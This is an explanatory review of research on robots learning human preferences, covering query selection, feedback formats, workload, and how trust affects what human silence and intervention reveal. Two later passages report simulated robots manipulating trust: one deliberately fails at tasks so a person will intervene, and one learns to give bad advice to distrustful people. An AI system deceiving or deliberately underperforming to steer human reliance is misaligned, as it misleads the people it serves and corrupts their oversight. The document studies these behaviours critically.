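The robot scores each possible question by its information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the reward weights, measured in bits. A choice between two paths can yield at most one bit. It yields the full bit when both answers are equally likely under the robot's current estimate and the person's answer is fully reliable.

The score has two parts:

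information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one answer has probability p and the other 1 − p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50:50 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the teacher will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the teacher's weights θ. The formula subtracts this second term because it comes from the teacher's unreliability, and the robot would learn nothing about preferences by resolving it.

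Suppose the robot in the mug problem thinks the teacher is equally likely to care mainly about the laptop or mainly about the person, and has ruled out everything else. It considers two pairs of paths. In each pair, one path suits a teacher who cares mainly about the laptop and the other suits one who cares mainly about the person. The robot therefore expects each answer with a probability of 50%, so the first term is 1 bit.

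In the first pair, the paths differ so much that either kind of teacher would pick the right one 95% of the time. The second term is 0.29 bits, so the gain is 0.71 bits. In the second pair, the paths are nearly alike, and teachers would pick the right one only 60% of the time. The second term rises to 0.97 bits, so the gain is only 0.03 bits. The robot would need at least 25 answers to questions like the second to learn as much as it expects to learn from one answer to a question like the first. In the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, teachers are 95% reliable when the paths differ by about 3 units of reward and 60% reliable when they differ by about 0.4.

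An older method, volume removal, has no second term. It scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to remove before the robot rescales its belief to add up to one. Both pairs get the same score because the robot is equally unsure of the answer to each. Showing the teacher the same path twice also gets that score. Whichever copy the teacher picks, the calculation halves the probability of every possible set of weights. That counts as a large cut, but rescaling restores the belief to exactly what it was. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no two-path question scores higher than this pointless one. They think volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to get stuck on a different one.

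### What makes a question hard

Fifteen participants answered questions from both methods about two simulations, one of a car on a highway and one of a machine that tosses an object into baskets. Twelve answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. Everyone got 30 comparisons, 15 from each method in shuffled order, and rated how easy each choice was. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < .005). Those questions also included fewer pairs that participants could not tell apart, though this difference was significant only in the simulations.

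At the end of each simulation, participants watched two trajectories, one planned with each learned reward, and preferred the one from information gain (p < .05). So the easier questions also taught the robot more from the same number of answers. However, the researchers had asked participants to rank the features by importance before starting, to keep their answers consistent. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who have not decided which features matter most.

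The robot never observes how hard a question is. It calculates the second term from the noisy-choice formula, in which a question is hard only if the two paths have similar rewards. In Xing's terms, the formula covers questions that are "hard because close" but not those that are "hard because hidden". For example, if two paths differ only in how near the mug passes to the laptop, and the laptop matters a lot, the robot will rate the question as easy, but a teacher who is watching the coffee may still answer at random.

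Overestimating the teacher's accuracy makes a robot overconfident here too. If it assumes the teacher answers correctly 95% of the time when the true rate is 60%, it will be 95% confident after a single answer but wrong 40% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on an accurate model of people, and suggest fitting the model to each user. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a different formula for how people respond, which robots can combine with any rule for choosing questions.

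People can also find a path hard to interpret, which the formula ignores. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that samples several possible sets of weights from its current belief, plans the best path for each, and shows the teacher the most informative pair. It also rearranges the scene in simulation, for example by moving the phone and headphones around the table, to find layouts in which the paths differ. In a simulated delivery task with simulated users, a rival method that picked its pairs from random movements in random layouts performed competitively.

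With 25 real participants, random movements did worse than CRED. People rated the random movements a median of 4.5 out of 7 for ease of choosing, against 6 for CRED, and reported a higher workload (2.67 against 1.83). After six comparisons in the delivery task, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.57 with the intended one, against 0.78 for CRED. In a second task, carrying coffee past electronics, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.97, but that difference was not significant. The researchers told participants which preferences to teach, so the correlations measure how well people could express a given preference, not how well they knew their own.

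Bıyık and colleagues suggest making questions easier by favouring pairs of paths that differ mainly in a single feature and by letting people answer "about equal". In simulation, the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning, partly because choosing it is evidence for weights that make the two paths worth nearly the same. The simulated users overlooked nothing, but a real teacher who has forgotten the laptop may honestly say "about equal" about two paths that they would rank very differently on reflection.

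### When to stop asking

Repeated questions lose value quickly. In the example with 95% reliable answers, the first answer is worth 0.71 bits, and a second answer to a similar question is worth 0.17 bits. If the second agrees with the first, a third is worth only 0.01 bits. If it contradicts the first, the robot is back at 50:50 and a third is again worth 0.71 bits.

This suggests a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and have the robot stop when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its gain. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot in the example would stop after two matching answers, and it would never ask the question that people get right only 60% of the time. The penalty can reflect how long a question takes to answer, how hard it is to interpret, or how many similar questions the person has already seen.

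However, someone has to set the cost, in bits, of asking a person a question. The researchers tuned this cost on 100 simulated users and then tested the rule on 100 others, so the cost was not based on any real person's fatigue. They mostly describe costs that depend on the question, and in their simplest version the fortieth question has the same cost as the first.

The robot also looks only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. The 2019 paper claimed that this shortcut was guaranteed to come close to the best sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) drops the claim, because information gain lacks a mathematical property that the guarantee needs when each question depends on earlier answers. The evidence that the shortcut works is therefore experimental.

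### Cheap answers and expensive ones

Comparisons are less tiring than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues report that people rated the physical demand of answering comparisons at 3.8, against 31.7 for guiding the robot's arm by hand, and found no evidence of greater mental workload. But each comparison gives the robot less information than a good demonstration would.

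The 2020 paper combines demonstrations with comparisons. The robot gets a rough estimate of the person's objective from one demonstration, then refines it with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields at least as much information as the reverse, because the robot can use the demonstration to choose its questions. Extra demonstrations do not always help. On a simulated arm that was hard to control, the robot learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than with one, apparently because the demonstrations were poor and led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

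Fifteen people then taught a real arm in two ways: with five demonstrations by keyboard, or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the second method produced the better robot and preferred to use it in future. They did not find it easier (p = .297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several people complained about the wait. One found it tricky to work out what the questions were getting at. (This study used volume removal, so the questions may have been harder than necessary.)

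Total effort matters most for people who tire easily. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen, and expressed their preferences about its speed, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person used three formats:

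- A questionnaire, in which they picked a level for each setting in seven situations, took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- Free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds and ranged from 4 to 226 words.
- Comparing every pair of configurations would have taken 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, by which time people had managed about 41.

That is roughly 44 seconds per comparison, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Comparisons also had the worst average on every part of the NASA-TLX. Free comments scored better than the questionnaire on mental and physical demand but slightly worse on effort and frustration. The researchers attribute this to one participant who had come straight from the comparisons and was still exhausted. If they are right, a tiring format can also spoil the feedback that follows it.

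Comparing the methods this way puts pairwise comparisons at a disadvantage, because no robot that chooses its questions by information gain would ask about all 153 pairs. Tung and colleagues got useful rewards from six comparisons per task. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons would demand too much of this group, but they did not test any.

Free comments are quick to give because somebody else has to interpret them. "That scared me, it's too fast!" might mean the robot should slow down everywhere, or only when it approaches from the side. In this study, language models first related each comment to the person's physical and psychological needs, using a framework from occupational therapy, and then turned it into rules for the robot. In early tests without the first step, the rules had severe logical errors. Participants mostly agreed with the final settings, and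 three occupational therapists judged them safe. But Shankar and colleagues could not compare the resulting behaviour with what the other formats would have produced, because nobody had finished the comparisons. The study shows that comments require less effort from people than exhaustive comparisons, but not which format gives the robot the more accurate objective.

Demonstrations also vary in how much they demand of the teacher. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to teach a robot arm three tasks by guiding it by hand, steering it with a joystick, or moving their own hand in front of a sensor. The results below are for the easiest and hardest tasks.

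| | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg: successful replays | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| Picking up a peg: length of demonstration | 17 s | 26 s | 38 s |
| Wrapping a cable: successful replays | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| Wrapping a cable: length of demonstration | 24 s | 65 s | 75 s |
| Mental demand, all tasks (1 to 7) | 1.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The joystick had the lowest physical demand of the three methods (1.6). It also had the highest mental demand, because people had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns and remember what each button did. All eight participants found guiding the arm by hand easiest, but two preferred gestures for future use. Guiding by hand also doesn't work for people who cannot reach or move the arm.

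Vanc and colleagues measured whether the arm could repeat a recorded movement, and did not have it learn a reward. Most failures were mistakes in carrying out the task, such as a poor grip, a misaligned probe or a missing last step, and few came from misunderstanding it. A robot learning a reward could take such mistakes for preferences, and that risk presumably grows with interfaces that keep people busy with buttons.

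When each answer takes little effort, people can give more answers, and some people who otherwise could not teach a robot can do so. But low effort does not make the answers accurate or informative. By Xing's result, if a quicker format halves the effort of each answer but also halves people's attention, the robot needs four times as many answers, so the person does twice as much work in total.

### Prompted and volunteered feedback

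In the experiments described so far, people had nothing to do but teach, whereas at work they would have to give feedback while doing their jobs. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of robots that learn from human feedback, published between 2020 and 2025. They screened 199 records and kept the 20 that used real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person. Five of these measured cognitive load, one perceived safety and one trust. Ten had fewer than 25 participants. The review may have missed some work because it searched only one database and the field has no settled vocabulary. Even so, researchers who measure effects on both robots and people have seldom measured whether people trust the robot they are teaching.

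The same paper reports an experiment on timing. In virtual reality, participants stood at a workstation and sorted objects into crates by colour. One humanoid robot brought and removed the crates, crossing paths with two others. It stopped whenever it came within a metre of a person or robot. Participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

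The researchers randomly split participants into two groups. In one, 23 people opened the rating window whenever they liked. In the other, the window popped up for 21 people after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The session lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires on workload, perceived safety and sense of control.

Prompted participants gave more ratings, 9.2 on average against 5.2. Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference in workload or in time spent per rating, but their conclusion that prompting yields more data without additional effort is stronger than the evidence allows. Their estimate of the workload difference is very uncertain (−0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to 0.48), so prompting could still moderately raise or lower workload. If each rating takes about as long with prompting as without, people who give nearly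 twice as many ratings also spend nearly twice as long on them.

The extra ratings were also less informative. Prompted people gave a thumbs-up 93% of the time, compared with 78% for people who volunteered their ratings. A robot can learn less from more predictable answers. A 93:7 split carries at most 0.37 bits per answer, and a 78:22 split at most 0.76. On a rough count that treats all answers alike, 9.2 prompted ratings could carry about 3.4 bits and 5.2 volunteered ones about 4.0, so the extra ratings may have provided no extra information.

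Volunteered ratings were also more closely related to how safe people felt than prompted ratings were. Among people who volunteered ratings, someone one unit higher on the normalised scale of perceived safety had nearly three times the odds of giving a thumbs-up, compared with 1.07 times among people who were prompted. The estimated difference between the two slopes is 1.0 on a log scale (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the direction is fairly clear but the size is uncertain. A robot that learned from the prompted ratings could have found out little about whether a worker felt safe.

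Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people who are asked at a fixed moment judge what has just happened rather than the earlier close pass that worried them. They also caution that the prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, when people may have felt inclined to approve. They add that the distance was always literally "sufficient", even for someone who found it uncomfortable, because the automatic stop prevented every collision. A prompt right after a close pass, or a question about comfort, might have worked much better. The experiment compares volunteered feedback with only one, rather unfavourable, way of prompting.

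They also see signs that volunteered ratings respond more than prompted ones to physical danger, which they measured by how soon the robot would have hit someone on its current course. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for the difference includes zero (−0.01 to 0.35). And if the analysis counts a thumbs-up as 1, as the averages suggest, it was the prompted group's ratings that tended to fall after closer approaches, while the volunteers' hardly changed.

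A robot that relies on people to volunteer feedback may get none from some of them, and the averages don't show this. Forty-eight people completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded four because they gave no feedback. Giving none was presumably easiest for people who got no prompts. A robot in a real workshop would still have to behave acceptably around such people, and what it can conclude from their silence depends on how much they trust it.

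### During the housework or afterwards

A person can volunteer that a robot came too close, because they noticed it themselves, but they will find it harder to volunteer what the robot doesn't know. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using facts about household objects, such as who owns a cup, what it is for and where it is kept. These facts are not reward weights, but a robot needs them to act on people's preferences, and a person teaching either one has to guess what the robot is missing.

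EgoAsk is a system that watches through the user's smart glasses. When somebody handles an object, EgoAsk lists household jobs the robot might later do with it and identifies missing personal facts that would change how the robot does them. A language model scores each missing fact from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot. The system multiplies the two scores, so it postpones asking about any fact that scores 0 on either. Unlike information gain, the combined score depends on when the question is asked as well as what it is. If the user is drinking from a cup, the system might ask, "What do you usually drink from this cup?"

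Eighteen people tidied up three sets of five objects in a mock home. With one set, they told the robot whatever they thought it should know. With another, the robot asked questions after the tidying, away from the table. With the third, it asked during the tidying. The robot asked at most three questions per object. The table shows mean ratings on a scale from 1 (least burdensome) to 7 (most burdensome).

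| | Person volunteers | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot still lacks | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall how they handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Participants who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Overall workload hardly differed (p = .546), but the kind of work did. People who had to volunteer information worried about what to say and what they had left out, and being asked questions, whether during or after the task, relieved much of that worry. Questions after the task made people think back, and one participant returned to the table to look. Questions during the task spared them this but interrupted them somewhat. The evidence for the interruption is weak, because the three conditions did not differ significantly overall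 (p = .096) and only the direct comparison between asking during and asking afterwards was significant (p = .046). The result on recall rests on a single questionnaire item, because answers to the three items meant to measure it were inconsistent. The afterwards condition also differed in more than timing, since the questions came in a batch and in another part of the room.

Researchers using only the NASA-TLX would have concluded that the timing made no difference. Coroiu and colleagues' workload result has the same limitation, because they did not ask separately about interruption.

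The two studies concern different kinds of knowledge, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether the robot should take the initiative. Workers in virtual reality knew when they felt crowded, but a prompt on a fixed schedule missed those moments. People tidying a room did not know what information the robot was missing until it asked a specific question. It seems sensible for a robot to ask about what it doesn't know and to give people an easy way to object at any time, though neither study tested the combination.

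Good timing is also hard to achieve. Because of processing delays, EgoAsk sometimes asked about an object after the user had moved on to the next. Some participants liked chatting while they worked, others preferred to finish first and answer in comfort, and one wanted to be able to pause the questions when busy. Hu and colleagues suggest that just before a robot speaks, it should check again that the question still fits what the person is doing.

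The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or complete, so it does not show which timing taught the robot most. Asking questions may also encourage people to leave things out. One participant could answer everything the robot asked but did not know whether the robot had overlooked the things it didn't ask about or just didn't need them, or whose job it was to point out an oversight.

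## How trust and reliance change what feedback reveals

Whether a person stays silent or intervenes depends on both their values and their trust in the robot. A worker who says nothing as a robot passes may be content with its behaviour or may have stopped checking it. A worker who takes over from the robot may dislike what it is doing, or may like the plan but doubt that the robot can carry it out. A robot that attributes silence and intervention only to the worker's values can learn values that the worker doesn't hold.

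### What silence is worth

Suppose a robot takes 100 actions, 20 of them wrong, and its teachers never correct a right one. An attentive teacher who catches 90% of errors leaves 82 actions uncorrected, 2 of them wrong, so an uncorrected action has about a 2% chance of being wrong. A distracted teacher who catches 30% of errors leaves 94 uncorrected, 14 of them wrong, so the chance is about 15%. A robot that assumes its teacher is attentive when the teacher is distracted underestimates this chance by a factor of about six.

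Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the robot performs the same action three times without a correction, and the teacher has an independent chance to notice an error each time. The chance that the action is wrong falls to about 1 in 4,000 with the attentive teacher, but only to about 1 in 13 with the distracted one. Even 1 in 13 is optimistic, because a teacher whose back is turned the first time may well have it turned the second time, and then the second silence adds no evidence.

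Jeon and colleagues treat a teacher's inaction as an endorsement of the robot's path. The strength of that endorsement depends on how often the teacher catches the robot's mistakes, which varies with how much they trust the robot and what else they are doing.

### Relying too much and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, and is commonly caused by false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A navigation system that learned from feedback and treated silence as approval would have taken those 24 hours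 as approval of its course. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments that produced both errors with nearly the same task. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each, and said whether there was a soldier in the picture. In one version, a computer aid gave its answer first. Participants knew it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They made errors 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right.

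Dzindolet and colleagues call this misuse, but the gap alone shows only that the aid influenced people. Anyone who sensibly gives some weight to a 90% accurate aid will also do worse on the pictures it gets wrong. A better sign of misuse is that the pattern appeared regardless of the aid's accuracy. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites similar evidence that people may keep relying on aids that are less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore them.

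In the other version, participants answered first and then saw the aid's answer. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own correct answers or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid did far better than they did, 81% still chose their own. In one of these experiments, 23% of participants explained that they trusted themselves more than the aid. Timing may not fully explain the contrast, since one version measured many quick judgments and the other a single choice about payment. Still, a robot that shows people its plan and then asks for approval resembles the version that produced misuse, so some of the approval may come from having seen the plan.

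Reliance can also persist out of habit. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days, controlling three subsystems by hand or leaving them to automation. One subsystem failed periodically. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control during a session, even after a failure. A person who leaves a robot running after a mistake may not have reconsidered whether to rely on it.

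### How workload changes trust and reliance

Complacency is a form of misuse in which people check automation too little because they don't suspect anything is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. So the distracted teacher in the illustration need not be careless. The same teacher might catch 90% of errors in a session set aside for teaching and 30% while doing another job.

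It is less clear whether workload changes trust itself. *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviews conflicting results. People who supervise a robot have tended to trust it less when their workload is higher, though not in every study. People who are assisted by a robot tend to rely on it more when they are busy, even if they doubt its advice. This fits the argument in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025) that trust is only one of several attitudes that affect how people behave towards a system.

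In Guo, Wu and colleagues' own experiment, 54 people built ten-block pyramids with a robot arm. They placed some blocks by steering the arm from a keyboard, and an algorithm placed the rest. In the easy session they could see the blocks directly, in the medium session they saw only camera images, and in the hard session those images were inverted. Before each of the algorithm's moves, they could take over, but they then gave up the reward for that block.

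People trusted the robot more after the hard session than after the easy one, both on a questionnaire (p = .049) and in a sharing game meant to measure trust through behaviour (p = .021). Within the hard session, however, those whose workload had risen most showed the smallest gains in trust. The difference between sessions may have little to do with mental load itself. With the inverted images, people took about seven times as long as the robot over each step, while the robot's performance stayed the same, so it may have gained trust because it did well by comparison. The researchers also suggest that people took over less often in the hard session, but their main results cover trust, rewards and the risk of collapse, not the number of takeovers.

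A robot cannot assume that a busy person trusts it more or less than an idle one, and it cannot infer a busy person's trust from their actions alone. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), for example, people who let a robot deliver medicine on its own instead of steering it may have done so only because they wanted to get on with their other job of counting medicines.

### Do people correct a good robot less?

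Few studies have measured how corrections or ratings change as trust varies. Only one of the 20 studies in the review by Coroiu and colleagues measured trust. The closest recent experiment varied the robot's competence, which usually affects trust. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm for 64 trials as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have failed in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the rest. Participants could push it onto a better course. They believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a script and everyone got full pay.

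When the arm took ordinary, efficient paths, people stepped in earlier with the good robot than with the poor one, after 13.5 seconds against 14.3. They also corrected 9.8% of the good robot's trials that would have succeeded, against 2.0% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues had instead expected people to trust the good robot, and so to correct it later and miss more of its failures, and to correct the poor robot needlessly. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. This fits *Teaching is a Process* (2026), which describes people as prompted to teach when a robot's behaviour conflicts with what they have in mind, whatever the robot's objective state.

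The paper's figures for missed failures are inconsistent. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the poor robot's failures and 2.8% of the good robot's, and that failures made up 4.1% of the trials people left alone with the poor robot and 7.1% with the good one. But the poor robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those, about 5 of some 21 uncorrected trials would have been failures, which is 26%, not 4.1%. All four figures fit if the labels for the two measures are swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the poor robot's failures and 7.1% of the good robot's, which matches the researchers' prediction that people would miss more failures by the robot they trusted more.

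If the labels are indeed swapped, higher expectations made people quicker to correct the good robot, but people still left a larger share of its failures uncorrected. Wang and colleagues recommend treating silence as a less reliable endorsement when the robot is good. But with the labels swapped, an uncorrected trial had an 11% chance of being a failure with the poor robot and a 3% chance with the good one, because the poor robot failed much more often. Interpreting silence therefore requires knowing the robot's error rate as well as the teacher's catch rate.

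However the two robots are labeled, participants caught at least 88% of each one's failures, but they had no other task and thought money depended on the result. They filled in a trust questionnaire at the end, but the analysis compares the two robots rather than comparing people who trusted them more with people who trusted them less, so it can't show whether trust caused either effect.

### Planning around a person who may step in

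If trust affects when people intervene, a robot can account for that trust in its planning. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that treats trust as a hidden quantity, estimates it from what people do, and chooses actions partly for their effect on it.

The robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person either stays put or intervenes and picks the object up. The team gets 1 point if the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. Dropping a bottle costs nothing, but dropping the can costs 4 points and the glass 9. An intervention scores 0. The model gives the probability that the person stays put as

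P(stay put) = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

where b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which depends on trust, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For someone with b = 0.9, leaving the glass to the robot is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points, so they stay put 86% of the time. For someone with b = 0.5 it is worth −3 points, and they stay put 5% of the time. With a bottle, the same two people stay put 71% and 62% of the time. Letting the robot take the glass is therefore strong evidence of trust, while letting it take a bottle is hardly any.

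The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, most sharply when it had been high. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar pattern in construction-style tasks, where even two errors made people less willing to hand work to the robot. But the model with trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4) and has more adjustable parameters, so the fit alone is weak evidence that trust drove the interventions.

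The experiments with the planning robot are more persuasive. A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first because it was worth the most. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles, which people let it take, and left the glass until last. Neither robot failed in these tests, so every intervention was unnecessary. In the online experiment, with 201 people, those working with the trust-aware robot intervened on the glass 31% less often than those working with the other. In the experiment with a real arm and 20 people, they intervened 71% less often. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

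The robot can infer trust from interventions only because it knows what the person wants. The researchers set the points and told participants what they were. Suppose somebody minds a broken glass three times as much (−27 points) but gives the robot an 80% chance of success. Leaving the glass to the robot is then worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 27 = −3 points to them, the same as for the doubter with b = 0.5. Both intervene 95% of the time, so the robot could not tell them apart from interventions on the glass alone. The doubter might come to trust the robot after seeing it move a few bottles safely, but the person who cares more about the glass has good reason to keep the robot away from it.

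A robot that plans around trust can also have reason to reduce it. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, lowered the reward for clearing bottles and allowed it to fail on purpose. The robot first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person didn't intervene, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would step in when it reached for the glass. This scored an average of −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. The lower trust was better calibrated, since the robot was bad at handling the glass. But the person's later intervention was partly a result of the robot's deliberate failure, and a robot learning values from that intervention would have to account for this.

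### Learning values from yes and no

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, use an estimate of trust to infer a person's values. In the task, a person searches a town for threats with advice from a robot. At each site, the robot recommends either using an armoured robot, which prevents injury but takes time, or going in without it. The person has two reward weights, one for health and one for time, that sum to 1. The robot tries to learn these weights from whether the person accepts its recommendations.

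The model assumes that the person accepts automatically with a probability equal to their trust, t. Otherwise they decide for themselves by the noisy-choice rule, which favours the recommended action with probability p. This gives

P(accept) = t + (1 − t)p

P(reject) = (1 − t)(1 − p)

Only p, the probability that a person would choose the robot unprompted, depends on the person's values. In the simulation, an injury and a delay each carry a penalty of 10. If the chance of a threat is 70%, a cautious person with a health weight of 0.7 expects a penalty of 3 from the delay if they use the armoured robot and 4.9 from injury if they go without it. With a rationality parameter of 1, they would choose the robot unprompted 87% of the time. A person in more of a hurry, with a health weight of 0.5, would choose it 18% of the time.

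Suppose these are the only two possibilities and the robot initially gives each a 50% probability. It recommends the armoured robot, and the person accepts or rejects the advice. The table shows the probability the robot should then assign to the person being the cautious one.

| Trust (t) | After acceptance | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 54% | 14% |

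Acceptance from a trusting person is weak evidence about their values, because they would probably have accepted whatever their values were. If trust stays at 0.8, ten acceptances in a row give the robot about as much information as one from somebody with no trust. Rejection is equally informative at every level of trust, because the factor (1 − t) is the same for both kinds of person and cancels out. But trusting people rarely reject anything, so in this example the expected information from one recommendation falls from 0.38 bits at zero trust to 0.04 bits at a trust of 0.8.

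A robot that doesn't account for trust applies the top row of the table to everyone. It treats each acceptance as strong evidence that the person shares the values behind its advice, so the people who trust it most seem to confirm whatever it already recommends.

The robot still has to estimate the person's trust, t. It does this by tallying good and bad experiences, where a recommendation is good if it turned out at least as well as the alternative by the person's own weights. Since the robot is still learning those weights, a mistake about them can also distort its estimate of trust. In the experiments in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), people also reported their trust on a slider after each site, which gave the robot a separate source of evidence.

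For a busy person, though, the slider may understate t, the formula's probability that the person accepts without consulting their own values, whatever the reason. Someone with no attention to spare may accept nearly everything while honestly reporting low trust. A robot that used the reported figure for t would then overestimate how much their acceptances reveal about their values.

### When a robot learns to give bad advice

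These calculations also depend on what people do when they don't trust a robot. In the model used by Bhat and colleagues, these people decide for themselves. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compares this "disuse" assumption with the assumption that people do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The paper simulates a similar search of 15 sites, where the robot advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear that slows them down.

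Under the reverse-psychology assumption, a distrusted robot does best by giving bad advice. If trust is 0.2, good advice leads to the right choice 20% of the time and bad advice 80% of the time. Bad advice also reduces trust when the person discovers what was at the site, which makes the next piece of bad advice more likely to work. The simulated robot planned only for the success of the mission, and it learned to give bad advice without being programmed to deceive.

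Even from a neutral starting point, the robot tended towards low trust. Very high and very low trust are about equally useful to this robot, but it can reach low trust faster because failures affect trust more than successes do. In the simulation, each success added 10 to a tally of good experiences and each failure added 20 to a tally of bad ones. Starting from 100 of each, one success raises trust from 0.50 to 0.52, while one failure lowers it to 0.45.

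The manipulation disappears if the robot assumes disuse, meaning that a distrustful person ignores its advice instead of doing the opposite. The robot then gains nothing by giving bad advice. This also assumes that the robot assesses the danger better than the person does. When Guo, Shi and Yang had the robot plan as if the person's information were accurate, it assigned a higher value to low trust than to high trust, because it did better when people ignored it. Chen and colleagues' robot dropped bottles for the same reason. Assuming disuse therefore removes the incentive to exploit contrariness, but the robot can still have other incentives to lower trust.

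The two assumptions also differ in what the robot can learn about the person's values. Under reverse psychology, both acceptance and rejection depend only on trust, so the robot can't learn what the person wants from either. Guo, Shi and Yang offer little support for this assumption. They cite evidence that people use reverse psychology with each other, but their own study is entirely simulated. In the simulation, the robot also performed worse when it wrongly assumed reverse psychology. With an accurate robot and an initial trust of 0.33, the average mission score was −809 when the robot assumed reverse psychology but the person decided for themselves (disuse), compared with −711 when it correctly assumed disuse.

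As another remedy, the researchers gave the robot a bonus for recommendations that increase trust, which shrank as the mission went on. When trust started high, at 0.67, the bonus barely lowered the average score. When trust started at 0.33 and people really were contrary, the average score of an accurate robot fell from −768 to −833, while final trust rose from 0.22 to 0.35. Even with the bonus, the robot gave bad advice to distrustful people at the last site, where it had almost nothing to gain from being trusted later.

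## Whether a robot that learns a person's values earns their trust

Much work on reward learning assumes that a robot earns trust and helps its team by learning what people want and acting on it. If so, people might also be more willing to keep teaching it. Bhat and Shi found little research that measured whether aligning a robot with people's values has these benefits, so they tested its effects on trust and teamwork with 54 students.

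### Three robots in one search mission

Participants searched a simulated town for gunmen. As in the task described earlier, a robot recommended at each site whether to send in an armoured robot first or go in without it. A mission had 40 sites, 23 of which held threats, and a limit of 25 minutes. Deploying the armoured robot took about 15 seconds, so using it at every site would take about 10 minutes. Meeting a gunman without it took 5 points off the soldier's health, so never using it would lose 115 points. Participants saw a drone's estimate of how likely a threat was at each site, and the robot had some information about threats that they lacked. The researchers asked participants to protect the soldier's health and finish quickly, but let them decide how much each goal mattered.

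Each person completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot:

- The non-learner assumed that the person shared its own reward weights.
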